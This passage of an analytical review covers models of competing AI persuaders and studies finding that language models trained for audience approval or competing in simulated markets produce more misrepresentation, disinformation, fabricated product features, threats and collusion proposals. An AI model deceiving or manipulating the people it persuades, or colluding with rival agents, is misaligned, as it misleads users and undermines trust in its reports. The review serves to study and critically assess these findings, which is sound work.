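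In the second guarantee, the user picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated utility), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With λ = 10 and two actions worth 0.6 and 0.5, she picks the better one 73% of the time. These mistakes lower her utility on average by at most ln(number of actions)/λ, or about 0.07 with two actions. Estimation error is a bigger problem, because the bound requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that she knows the value of each of two actions to within 0.1, with a 1% chance of failure. Real conversations may settle much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

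The third guarantee fits cases where a person chooses one chatbot or a company signs a contract with one provider. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) has a similar result for an audience that picks one persuader. If the persuaders are even slightly uncertain about one another's preferences, the audience gets the full benefit of the information in every equilibrium. Collina and colleagues point out that this result relies on some chance that each persuader is perfectly aligned with the audience, an assumption their own result doesn't need.

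Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a defence lawyer is added to Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Every weighted average of their utilities is at least 0.5 away from the judge's, so the theorem guarantees her nothing, even though full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome.

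Collina and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that having several differing advisers isn't enough to help the person they advise. Both lawyers care somewhat about the truth, their utilities add up to the judge's, and the chance of guilt is 2/3. If each lawyer plans as though he were the only one, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence chooses a signal that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without any evidence, whereas full information would give her 2. She benefits from having both lawyers only if they respond to each other, so AI systems that owners tune separately, as El and Zou tuned theirs, may not provide that benefit.

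### Opposing biases cancel and shared biases remain

The weighted average is easiest to understand with two drugs. Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective includes both the patient's outcome and a gain, b, when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and one system for each.

| Doctor's choice | System A's extra gain | System B's extra gain | Average |
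|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | b | 0 | b/2 |
| Drug B | 0 | b | b/2 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctor must choose one of the drugs, the average extra gain is b/2 whichever she chooses. Setting c to −b/2 removes it, so ε = 0 and the doctor does as well as she would with an unbiased system, however large b is.

This fails in the third row because nobody sponsors the choice of no drug. The average favours either drug by b/2. The best constant, −b/4, leaves an error of b/4 in each direction, and unequal weights increase it. The guarantee therefore allows the doctor to lose up to 2ε = b/2.

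The doctor won't necessarily lose that much. System A gains nothing when she prescribes drug B needlessly, and since its objective also includes the patient's welfare, it has an incentive to tell her. It loses that incentive if both systems earn b from a prescription of either drug, perhaps because a pharmacy chain pays them both. Then ε = b/2, and if b is larger than the harm from a needless prescription, both systems benefit from the prescription and neither has an incentive to warn her.

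Competition therefore removes opposing biases but can leave in place any bias that all the systems share. Adding more systems with the same bias won't help, but adding a system that gains b when the doctor prescribes nothing, such as an insurer's, would bring ε back to zero in both versions of the example.

The same distinction applies to systems whose makers tried to align them and missed. If each system's errors are independent and centred on what the user wants, Collina and colleagues show that a simple average gets within ε of her utility, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of systems k satisfies

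k > (ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / (2ε²)

With 10 actions, 10 states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 415 systems. Independence is also a strong assumption for models that learn from much of the same text. If they all learn the same error from that text, averaging won't remove it.

### Tests on data and in simulated competition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted combinations of systems come closer to a user's utility than any single system does. For ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 scenarios under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense, and treated these scores as the user's utility. They had GPT-4.1 rephrase the prompt 100 times and treated each version as a different system. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the user's utility was the average human rating of each film, and the systems were again 100 versions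 of a prompt.

With all 100 systems, the best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single system's on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. When the weights also had to add up to one, the reductions were 52% and 71%. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single system. The best combinations gave weight to only about 18 systems on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Results were similar when the prompts described quite different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

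The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains people's answers to Pew Research surveys and the answers of nine language models. In tests on 50 people from each survey panel, the best non-negative combination of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model did. Adding models generally improved the match.

These results give the assumption some support, but they don't measure the ε in the theorems, which is the largest error over every action and state. The tests used average squared error, which can be small even if the systems are badly wrong about a few important cases. In the first ETHICS test, the "user" was also a language model, and the systems were rewordings of its own prompt. The errors of such systems are probably closer to random than those of models whose makers want to sell different things.

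Collina and colleagues ran a separate simulation to test what happens when systems compete. They used two invented sets of utilities and one from MovieLens, in which each of the six advisers was a fan of a different film genre. Each system began with the signal it would use alone, and the user picked the system that served her best. The others then took turns offering her something better, as long as they also gained, until no system could improve its position.

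The user always got at least the minimum the theory guarantees, and usually more. She generally did better when ε was lower. Going from one system to two usually improved her result significantly. For about 25% of the groups of MovieLens advisers, this process also gave her a better result than the worst possible equilibrium. But the user in these simulations had no information of her own, heard a single message and knew exactly what each system was worth to her.

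### Different users and personalised systems

The results so far concern one user, or many with identical preferences. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend them to users who want different things. They assume that each provider's utility is a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's own utility is close to some weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user, with no negative weights. If providers can give each user a different system, then in every equilibrium each user gets nearly what a perfectly aligned system would give her.

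If each provider must give everyone the same system, this guarantee can fail completely. The following example is based on one of their constructions, with the story and numbers added here. Two investors can each pick one of 100 shares or stay out, and only one share will rise. Picking that share is worth 1, staying out is worth 0.02, and a wrong pick is worth nothing. Two brokers know which share will rise. Broker 1 earns 1/3 if investor 1 picks it and 2/3 if investor 2 stays out. Broker 2 earns the same amounts with the investors swapped.

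If both brokers' systems reveal nothing, both investors stay out, because a random guess is worth only 0.01, and each broker earns 2/3. A broker whose system names the share to everyone would earn only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium. With personalised systems, broker 1 gains by telling investor 1 privately, and broker 2 gains by telling investor 2. This competition leaves both investors informed and much better off, while each broker's earnings fall to 1/3.

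Collina and colleagues also give a stronger condition under which a single system for everyone can work. Each provider's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the users' utilities, and it must be possible, for instance, for providers to reveal everything they know. One new user with different preferences can remove this guarantee for everyone else, whereas existing users keep it if the systems are personalised.

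They tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The fitting error for the stronger condition was about 30–40% larger than for the weaker one. The stronger guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how well some provider covers the worst-served group. With one model, this factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model, and adding one or two more models reduced it by orders of magnitude. Even with a factor of 7, the bound guarantees nothing if the error is above about 0.07, because utilities only range from 0 to 1. Some groups were consistently harder to match than others. Among political groups, these were people who called themselves very conservative.

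### How far the assumptions hold

All of these results require persuaders who can't change what they have committed to show. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report the outcome of his investigation even if it hurts his case. Collina and colleagues argue that a trained model is a commitment of this kind, because its weights are expensive to change and stay fixed once the provider deploys it. They accept that the argument weakens as systems begin to remember and adapt. A fixed AI model can also make things up, as El and Zou's did about the watch case, and the courtroom model doesn't account for invented evidence.

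Partial commitment may be enough, though. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official report is sometimes replaced by whatever message the interested party prefers, and the audience can't tell when. If this happens in the courtroom, the prosecutor can still get 60 convictions by making the official investigation more honest, as long as the official report reaches the judge at least 4/7 of the time. Below 4/7, too many innocent defendants are reported guilty, so the judge never convicts.

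An opponent still helps the judge in this setting. Suppose both lawyers' official reports reveal everything, but each lawyer independently replaces his report 20% of the time. The reports agree in 80 of the 100 cases, and they are right in all 80. In the other 20, the chance of guilt is still 30%, so the judge acquits. She is right in 94 cases, compared with 70 when she heard only the prosecutor.

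Whether the audience knows the persuaders' rules matters more. If the judge believes that the investigation points to guilt for 3 in 7 innocent defendants, but it does so for all of them, she convicts all 100 and is right in only 30 cases. She would have done better with no investigation. After enough cases she would notice too many reports of guilt, but a shopper who buys one watch case has no such record. Personalisation makes exaggeration even harder to notice, because the shopper can learn little about the system she faces from other customers' experience. An averaging audience ignores the persuaders' rules, so persuaders gain by exaggerating.

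The guarantee for personalised systems is limited to evidence that all the relevant providers have. It compares the user's result with what an aligned provider could tell her using only that evidence. If one shop knows that its watch cases crack after a year and no rival can find out, the theorem does not guarantee that she will hear about it. The assumption of equal access to evidence is more reasonable for AI systems that work from the same public sources. It is least reasonable for a company's private data about its own product, which is often what a customer most needs to know.

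The last assumption is that the user can tell which system serves her best. Collina and colleagues call for future protocols that don't depend on "computationally implausible behavior" from the participants. Even a careful trial is unreliable when systems are close in accuracy. If one system is right 80% of the time and another 75%, a user who tests each on 100 questions will pick the worse one about one time in five. A provider that improves its system by five percentage points therefore can't count on her choosing it.

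She also needs to know the right answers to her test questions. A shopper finds out within a day whether the case fits her watch, but a voter never sees how the losing candidate would have governed, so she has little basis for judging which campaign's system gave her the better advice. Experiments on debate, covered in a later section, examine whether human judges can recognise the better argument when they don't know the answer themselves.

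## The view that competition rewards whatever the measure counts

Viewers who can't tell which system serves them best still click, watch and buy, and the systems' owners count those actions. On the second view of competition, a persuader that avoids a misleading trick does worse than a rival that uses it, so competition spreads the trick instead of exposing it. The theory comes from models of creators on online platforms, and El and Zou's experiment is its main test with language models.

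### Why clickbait and quality rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, describe a platform where creators compete to be recommended. Each creator makes one item, such as a video clip, and chooses how much quality and how much clickbait to put in it. Clickbait here means anything that raises engagement but makes the clip worse for the viewer, such as a misleading thumbnail, an outraged tone or a trick that keeps her watching after she has stopped enjoying it. The platform excludes clips that aren't worth the viewer's time, because she would leave, and recommends the remaining clip with the most engagement.

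In one of their examples, a clip with quality q and clickbait g has these values:

creator's cost = q + γ·g

engagement = q + g

viewer's utility = q − g/t + α

Here γ, which is always below 1, is the cost of clickbait relative to quality, t is the viewer's tolerance for clickbait, and α is her utility from a clip that took no effort. She leaves if her utility is below zero.

Suppose there are two creators, a recommendation is worth 1 to each, clickbait is free (γ = 0), and t and α are both 1. A creator who wants more engagement adds clickbait first, because it is free. She can add it until the viewer is about to leave, which happens when clickbait g equals quality q plus 1. Beyond that point, more clickbait works only if she also raises quality. A clip with no quality can have up to 1 unit of clickbait, and a clip with quality 0.5 can have up to 1.5, so the better clip also has more clickbait.

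Every clip then has engagement of 2q + 1, and the one with higher quality wins. If both creators choose the same quality, either can win outright by adding slightly more. They keep outbidding each other until quality costs almost as much as the recommendation is worth. The creator who is behind then does better by spending nothing, which lets the other cut back too, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the mixed equilibrium, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A creator who chooses quality q then wins with probability q and spends q, so every choice earns zero on average and neither creator can gain by changing.

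The viewer sees the better of the two clips, which has an average quality of 2/3 and average clickbait of 5/3. Her average utility is 2/3 − 5/3 + 1 = 0. If the platform instead chose at random among the clips she was willing to watch, neither creator would have a reason to improve quality or add clickbait, and she would get a plain clip worth 1 to her.

| How the platform chooses | Quality watched | Clickbait watched | Viewer's utility |
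|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

In this model, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but clickbait cancels all of the benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if viewers are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking always leaves viewers worse off than random recommendation, however many creators compete. If α is zero or negative, both methods leave viewers with zero benefit. All the creators gain from clickbait, so competition doesn't remove this shared bias, just as it wouldn't remove the bias of two drug systems paid by the same pharmacy chain.

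The model assumes that viewers can judge a clip's quality and clickbait before they watch, so they never do worse than the zero payoff they would get by leaving. A shopper who buys a watch case because the pitch falsely promised silicone lacks this protection, because she discovers the material only after paying.

### Costlier clickbait and mixed audiences

Making clickbait harder to produce can lower quality in this model. Raising the effort clickbait takes to half that of quality (γ = 0.5) cuts the average quality watched in the example from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put much of their effort into clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that making clickbait harder lowers quality whenever viewers are alike and α is high enough. They suggest that a platform could therefore raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game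 it.

But higher quality doesn't necessarily make viewers better off. In the same example, the viewer's utility rises from 0 to 0.08 when clickbait becomes harder to produce, because some creators stop before they reach the most she will tolerate. A platform that made gaming its formula effortless again by publishing it would give her much better clips but leave her slightly worse off.

The results change when viewers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. A creator who adds enough clickbait to win tolerant viewers drives away the others, so each clip competes for roughly one group. With ten equally large groups, winning one is worth only a tenth as much as winning everybody, so creators invest correspondingly less in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N well-separated groups, where clickbait takes no effort to add, in which the average quality watched is at most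 1/N, compared with 2/3 when the platform ranks by quality. With enough groups, total engagement, the platform's own measure, can also be lower than under quality ranking, which never happens in this model if viewers are alike.

Engagement ranking also doesn't always do worse than random recommendation when viewers differ. In a version of the model based on viewing time, with two groups of viewers, it can do better if the groups' tolerances are close together and worse if they are far apart. Anyone applying the result that engagement ranking is worse than chance to a real platform therefore needs to know something about its audience.

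Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the link between clickbait and quality in a Twitter survey, in which 1,730 people answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured clickbait by the reader's rating of how angry the writer seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The two were weakly correlated. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if angrier tweets always had more likes, was 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds, it was close to zero.

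This is weak support for the theory. Likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation could just mean that anger attracts likes, whatever the quality of the tweet. A better test would measure quality independently of the audience's immediate reaction, for example with fact-checkers' ratings.

### Paying creators for views or for satisfaction

The harm in the clickbait model comes from a measure that rises when viewers are worse off. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, study creators who earn exactly what viewers gain. In their model, the platform shows each viewer the K items that suit her best, and she picks one, partly at random. Creators choose what to make, and their choices may leave some viewers with nothing they like.

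Suppose three creators serve 300 sports fans, 100 travel fans and 100 cookery fans. The platform shows each viewer one item, which is worth 1 to her if it is on her topic and 0 otherwise. If all three creators make sports videos, each earns 100. A creator who switched to travel or cookery would also earn 100, so none can gain by switching, and this is an equilibrium. Total satisfaction is 300, but it would be 500 if each creator took a different topic.

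Yao and colleagues prove that the loss is never much worse than this. When creators are rewarded for their viewers' satisfaction, the best possible total satisfaction is always less than twice the total in any equilibrium. A similar guarantee holds for the average over time if creators learn by trial and error using no-regret algorithms. Showing more items reduces the possible loss. When viewers' choices are only slightly random, the upper limit on the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total falls from 2 with one item to 1.84 with five, and in one set of simulated games the worst ratio fell from 1.72 to 1.42.

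The guarantee disappears if creators earn money for views regardless of how satisfied viewers are. In an invented example based on Yao and colleagues' construction, 900 casual viewers each get 0.01 units of satisfaction from a general-interest clip and none from a specialist one, while 100 enthusiasts each get 1 unit from a specialist clip and none from a general one. Creator A can make either kind of clip, and creator B can make only general ones. The platform again recommends one clip to each viewer.

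| What A makes | A's views | A's viewers' satisfaction | Everyone's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General clip | 500 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Specialist clip | 100 | 100 | 109 |

If A is rewarded for views, A makes a general clip and total satisfaction is 9. Rewarding A for satisfaction instead leads A to make the specialist clip, which raises the total to 109, about twelve times as much. The ratio would grow without limit as casual viewers got less from general clips. Yao and colleagues note that real platforms use both kinds of reward, more often rewarding established creators for engagement and new ones for exposure.

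Yao and colleagues call the reward that works well "engagement", but they define the word differently from Immorlica and colleagues, so their result need not contradict the clickbait model. The first paper equates engagement with the viewer's utility and assumes the platform can predict how well each item suits her, whereas the second also counts clickbait that reduces her utility. A platform that pays by watch time can't rely on Yao and colleagues' guarantee unless people also enjoy what they watch longest.

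### Training language models on an audience's choices

El and Zou tested whether training on a simulated audience's approval produces harmful messages. For each product, candidate or article, the audience commented on two messages from the model before choosing one. They used 1,024 items from each of the three tasks for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive while staying true to the source.

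They compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model on whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discarded the other message. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict the comments of all 20 audience members. The idea was that comments can show which parts of a message worked, while a vote applies only to the whole message.

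Both methods usually made the models more persuasive. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 |
| Sales | Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 |
| Elections | Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 |
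| Social media | Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 |

To measure harm, El and Zou had another model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question about each message. They call these questions probes. The next table shows the percentage of messages each probe flagged.

| Probe | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
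| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
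| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rates rose in every row except Llama's disinformation on social media, where both methods reduced them. El and Zou use the term "Moloch's Bargain" for this pattern, in which persuaders become less honest or safe as they gain an advantage over competitors. Instructions to stay faithful to the source didn't prevent the increases.

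### How large the harm was

Relative changes make these results look more dramatic than they are. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's fell by 29%, from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57. El and Zou report an average rise of 71% across both models and training methods. Averaging the rates first gives a rise of only 11%, from 4.72% to 5.23%. After training, Llama still produced more of this disinformation than Qwen.

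The sales figures depend on very few messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation under rejection fine-tuning is about five extra pitches in 1,024, and this version of the model was hardly more persuasive than the original. Llama's 14% rise under text feedback is about three extra pitches. Each figure is an average over three runs of the probe, and for Qwen's text-feedback model the results of these runs overlap with those for the untrained model. Repeating the probe doesn't show how much the results would change if El and Zou trained the models again.

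The abstract adds another problem, because two of its three headlines combine results from different models or training methods.

| Headline | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Results that belong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales up 6.3%, deceptive marketing up 14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 6.3 with 5.7%, or 5.9 with 14.0% |
| Vote share up 4.9%, disinformation up 22.3%, populism up 12.5% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 4.9 with 26.2% and 8.5%, or 2.4 with 22.3% and 12.5% |
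| Engagement up 7.5%, disinformation up 188.6%, harmful encouragement up 16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | As stated |

The correct pairs still show gains alongside harms, so the mistake doesn't overturn the finding, but it would be wrong to quote the first two headlines as the result of training one model. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats El and Zou's original figures. It also describes the gains as percentage increases in sales, vote share and engagement, although they are percentage points of simulated choices.

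El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between performance and harm in 8 of 10 cases. Each case compares one model before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback, so each correlation is based on at most three points, too few to show that bigger gains bring more harm. In the sales task, for example, Llama gained slightly more from rejection fine-tuning than from text feedback, but misrepresented products less often.

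The extra falsehoods can't explain most of the gain in sales either. Three more misleading pitches in 1,024 would raise Llama's win rate by at most 0.3 points, even if each went from losing every vote to winning every vote, but the actual gain was 5.9 points. In the social-media task, the extra disinformation could account for at most 3.1 of Qwen's 7.5 points. Most of the gain in both tasks must therefore have come from something else, perhaps better style or exaggeration that the probes didn't flag. If it was style, an owner might be able to keep most of the gain while filtering out the falsehoods.

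### What the probes and the audience measured

The disinformation probe checks whether a message introduces numbers or quantitative claims that its source doesn't contain. It flagged a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. But it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim that contained no number. The populism probe checks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". El and Zou argue that such language oversimplifies issues and divides people, although they accept that populism can express genuine public feeling. A candidate who honestly holds populist views could trigger this probe without misleading anyone.

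El and Zou checked each probe against human labels on 20 messages. Four of the probes each matched the labels on 18 messages. The probe for unsafe encouragement matched on 16, and the other four were harmful messages it missed. This is reasonable agreement, but a balanced sample of 20 is weak evidence of how a probe performs when only 1% or 2% of messages are harmful. At those rates, a few false alarms per hundred messages would outnumber the real cases.

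The audience was also unusual because its personas came from a dataset of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. A single model played all of them, so they may share tastes that real people don't have. The personas never learned whether a claim was true, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

When they repeated the experiment with personas made from age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models again became more persuasive, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. Harm rose in 13 of the 20 combinations of model, method and probe, compared with 18 when the personas were film characters.

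This mixed result fits the view that training rewards whatever the measure counts. When the audience's tastes change, so do the most successful messages and the harms that come with them. The result is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that training for approval reliably makes a model more dishonest.

El and Zou tested one model on real people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants who passed attention checks, and about half of the participants saw each pair. One description came from the original Llama and the other from Llama trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

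The reported p-value, about 0.00016, was calculated as if all 925 choices were independent, but about 19 people judged each pair. In some pairs, one description may have been clearly better, so most of the 19 people would have chosen it. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the test statistic would fall from 3.78 to about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result is still encouraging for the simulation, but it covers only one model, method and task.

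It also provides little evidence about deception. At the rate found in the simulation, only one or two of the trained model's 49 descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation. Participants liked the trained model's writing, but the study didn't test whether false claims were the reason. A later section covers trials on people that measured accuracy more directly and found that it can fall as persuasion improves.

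### Whether approval or rivalry caused the change

El and Zou's experiment has no condition without competition. Both messages in training come from the same model, so a shop with no competitors could train its model in the same way, using two versions of its own pitch. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence about the effects of optimising for approval than about the effects of competition.

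A suitable control would train the same model on an audience that sees one pitch at a time and says whether it would buy. If the harms rose just as much, the comparison between messages wouldn't be the cause. A second control would train the model on randomly chosen messages, to show how much fine-tuning alone changes its behaviour.

The clickbait model predicts that rivalry matters. With α = 1 and one creator, the platform would recommend her clip whatever she did, so she would have no reason to add clickbait and the viewer's utility would be 1. With two creators and clickbait that is free to add, the viewer's utility is 0. This difference depends on creators caring only about being recommended. A lone creator who earned more for each extra minute of viewing would have a reason to add clickbait.

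As of October 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated El and Zou's experiment, but several 2026 papers test parts of the argument. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest to testing the part about training, and its results are less alarming. It reports a deception rate of 51% before fine-tuning. Training towards business outcomes raised the rate by at most 8 points, which wasn't a statistically clear change. Training towards honesty with a reward for outcomes lowered it to 40%. However, training on dialogues graded for deception made lies succeed more often, whichever direction the reward favoured.

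*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) gives better support to the view that systems adapt to whatever the market pays for. In one condition, agents began using fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and their answers became less accurate. Nobody had told them the payment rule or given them feedback. They weren't trying to persuade anyone, but as in the clickbait model, the population moved towards what was rewarded and lost something that wasn't rewarded.

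The evidence on rivalry itself is mixed. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents could file reports under a scheme meant to enforce norms, and increasing their number from 16 to 32 or 64 made no meaningful difference to the rate of false reports. *DecepEval* (2026) tested deception in recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In tool-use tasks, offering an incentive raised deception more than any other condition for eight of nine models. Pressure from adverse consequences had the smallest effect for seven of them. If this carries over to persuasion, the promise of a sale may matter more than the threat of losing one to a competitor.

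Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined competition without any training to win. They studied 20 simulated years in which language models, usually four at a time, ran rival vending-machine businesses and emailed one another. The instructions were to pursue profit and didn't mention deception. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. When models from two other companies classified the emails, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%.

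About 65% of the flagged emails contained false claims, many of which could have been careless mistakes. The agents made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked against their own bank records, and in 73% of these cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. The main classifier checked 131 emails that contained false claims and had summaries of the agent's reasoning available. It found no summary that confirmed an intention to mislead, though summaries can leave such an intention out.

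Other agents' behaviour did seem to matter. If an agent had recently received a misaligned email from another agent, the odds that its next email to that agent would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. Falling revenue had no detectable effect. But Li and colleagues compare only the profits of competing agents and agents working alone, so the study can't show whether competition increased the number of false claims. The emails also went to other businesses, whereas El and Zou's messages were for customers, voters and readers.

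It is also unclear how often dishonesty wins. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents bidding for contracts deceived by default, and that they lied more but did no better when explicitly permitted to deceive. GPT-5's density of deception rose from 0.64 to 0.78 in single-round bidding, while win rates in that setting stayed below 12%. In a tournament between language models in *MemeEconomy* (2026), the two winners were among the agents that behaved safely. If lies don't raise the measure of success, an owner who optimises for that measure has no reason to produce more of them.

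*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace designed so that lying is profitable. Buyers prefer listings with more desirable features, and the language models acting as merchants can invent features. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of listings contained fabrications, depending on the model, even though the merchants had instructions to be honest. They fabricated less when complaints lowered their ratings, reduced their sales and triggered a reminder to reconsider their behavior.

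## The view that opposing efforts cancel and leave exaggeration and cost

The third view of competition is that rival persuaders mostly cancel out one another's efforts. If every seller in a market exaggerates, none gains an advantage over the others by doing so, just as the two campaigns that both exaggerated still split the vote 50–50. Models based on this view predict how much rivals exaggerate, where the audience's opinion ends up and how much the rivals spend to stay level.

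### Why persuaders go to the extreme

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, model n persuaders who try to move one averaging listener. Persuader i picks a message x_i from a limited range and wants her opinion to end at a target, t_i:

opinion = w_0·x_0 + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n

loss of persuader i = (opinion − t_i)²

The weight w_i is persuader i's influence, which might depend on its advertising budget. The term w_0·x_0 covers influences that no persuader controls.

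The proof uses a *potential function*, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a persuader's loss whenever that persuader alone changes its message. Here it is

φ = opinion² − 2·(w_1·t_1·x_1 + … + w_n·t_n·x_n)

The messages form a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when φ is at its minimum, so at least one such equilibrium always exists. Persuaders reach one if they take turns choosing best responses. Each persuader needs to see its rivals' latest messages but doesn't need to know their targets.

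The slope of φ with respect to x_i is 2·w_i·(opinion − t_i). A persuader whose message is inside the range could move it either way, so in equilibrium this slope must be zero, and the listener's opinion must equal t_i, the persuader's target. Her opinion can't equal two different targets, so at most one persuader stops short of the extreme.

For example, suppose that persuader A wants to move a listener to 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, persuader B wants to move her to 4, and she settles on the average of what they say. If both state their targets, she ends at 3. But if B says 4, A can bring her to 2 by saying 0. B would then need to say 8 to bring her to 4, but the scale stops at 6. They end up saying 0 and 6, and she is at 3 again.

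With targets of 1 and 2, A again says 0, but B only has to say 4 to bring her to 2. A would have to say −2 to pull her back to 1, which it can't do, so B wins.

| Targets | Opinion if both are honest | Equilibrium messages | Opinion in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0 and 6 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0 and 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 0 and 6 | 3 |

The top row, where the targets are equally far from the middle of the scale, is the only one in which exaggeration leaves the listener where honesty would have. Whenever one target is below 3 and the other above it, she ends at 3. Her final position therefore depends heavily on the limits of the scale. If persuaders could claim anything from 0 to 12, those with targets of 2 and 4 would say 0 and 8, and she would end at 4 instead of 3.

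In this version of the game, rivalry causes the exaggeration, because a lone persuader whose message settled the listener's opinion would state its target. Wu and colleagues also consider persuaders who want to push opinion as far as possible in one direction. Their best message is the most extreme one, whatever anyone else does, so a lone persuader of this kind would exaggerate just as much. A campaign that wants every vote it can get is probably closer to this second version.

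### Average opinion and lost information

The average can stay the same even when all information is lost. Suppose two reviewers know a watch case's true quality, on the same scale from 0 to 6. A rival brand pays one of them, who wants the shopper's estimate to be one point too low, and the maker pays the other, who wants it one point too high. If each reviewer states the estimate they want the shopper to reach, the average is always the true quality. In equilibrium, though, they say 0 and 6 for every watch case with a quality between 2 and 4, so the shopper estimates 3 for all of them. Her estimate is exactly right for a case of quality 3, but she can't tell a 2.1 from a 3.9.

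Persuaders can also create the appearance of disagreement where they agree. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, two persuaders disagree about one issue but want the listener to hold the same opinion on another. Taking opposite extremes on the second issue is still an equilibrium, because their messages cancel there too. The listener ends up with the opinion both persuaders wanted on that issue, even though they argued opposite sides.

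The result changes if persuaders choose from a fixed set of items, such as the day's news articles. Suppose the available articles have positions of ±2, ±4 and ±8, the persuaders' targets are −0.25 and 0.25, and each persuader shows the reader one article. Showing −2 and 2 is an equilibrium, and so is showing −8 and 8. The reader's average is 0 in both cases, so you can't tell from the average whether she read two mild articles or two extreme ones.

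Wu and colleagues simulated a case in which the audience is an algorithm that learns from human preferences, as in language model training. Two annotators each labelled 10,000 pairs of responses, with numbers standing in for the text. Their true ideal responses were −0.1 and 0.3, and they could pretend to have any ideal from −1 to 1. When both were honest, the algorithm settled on 0.103. They then took turns relabelling:

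1. The first annotator pretended to have an ideal of −0.536, which moved the result to −0.101.
2. The second went to the maximum of 1, which moved it back to 0.209.
3. The first went to −1, and the result settled at 0.024.

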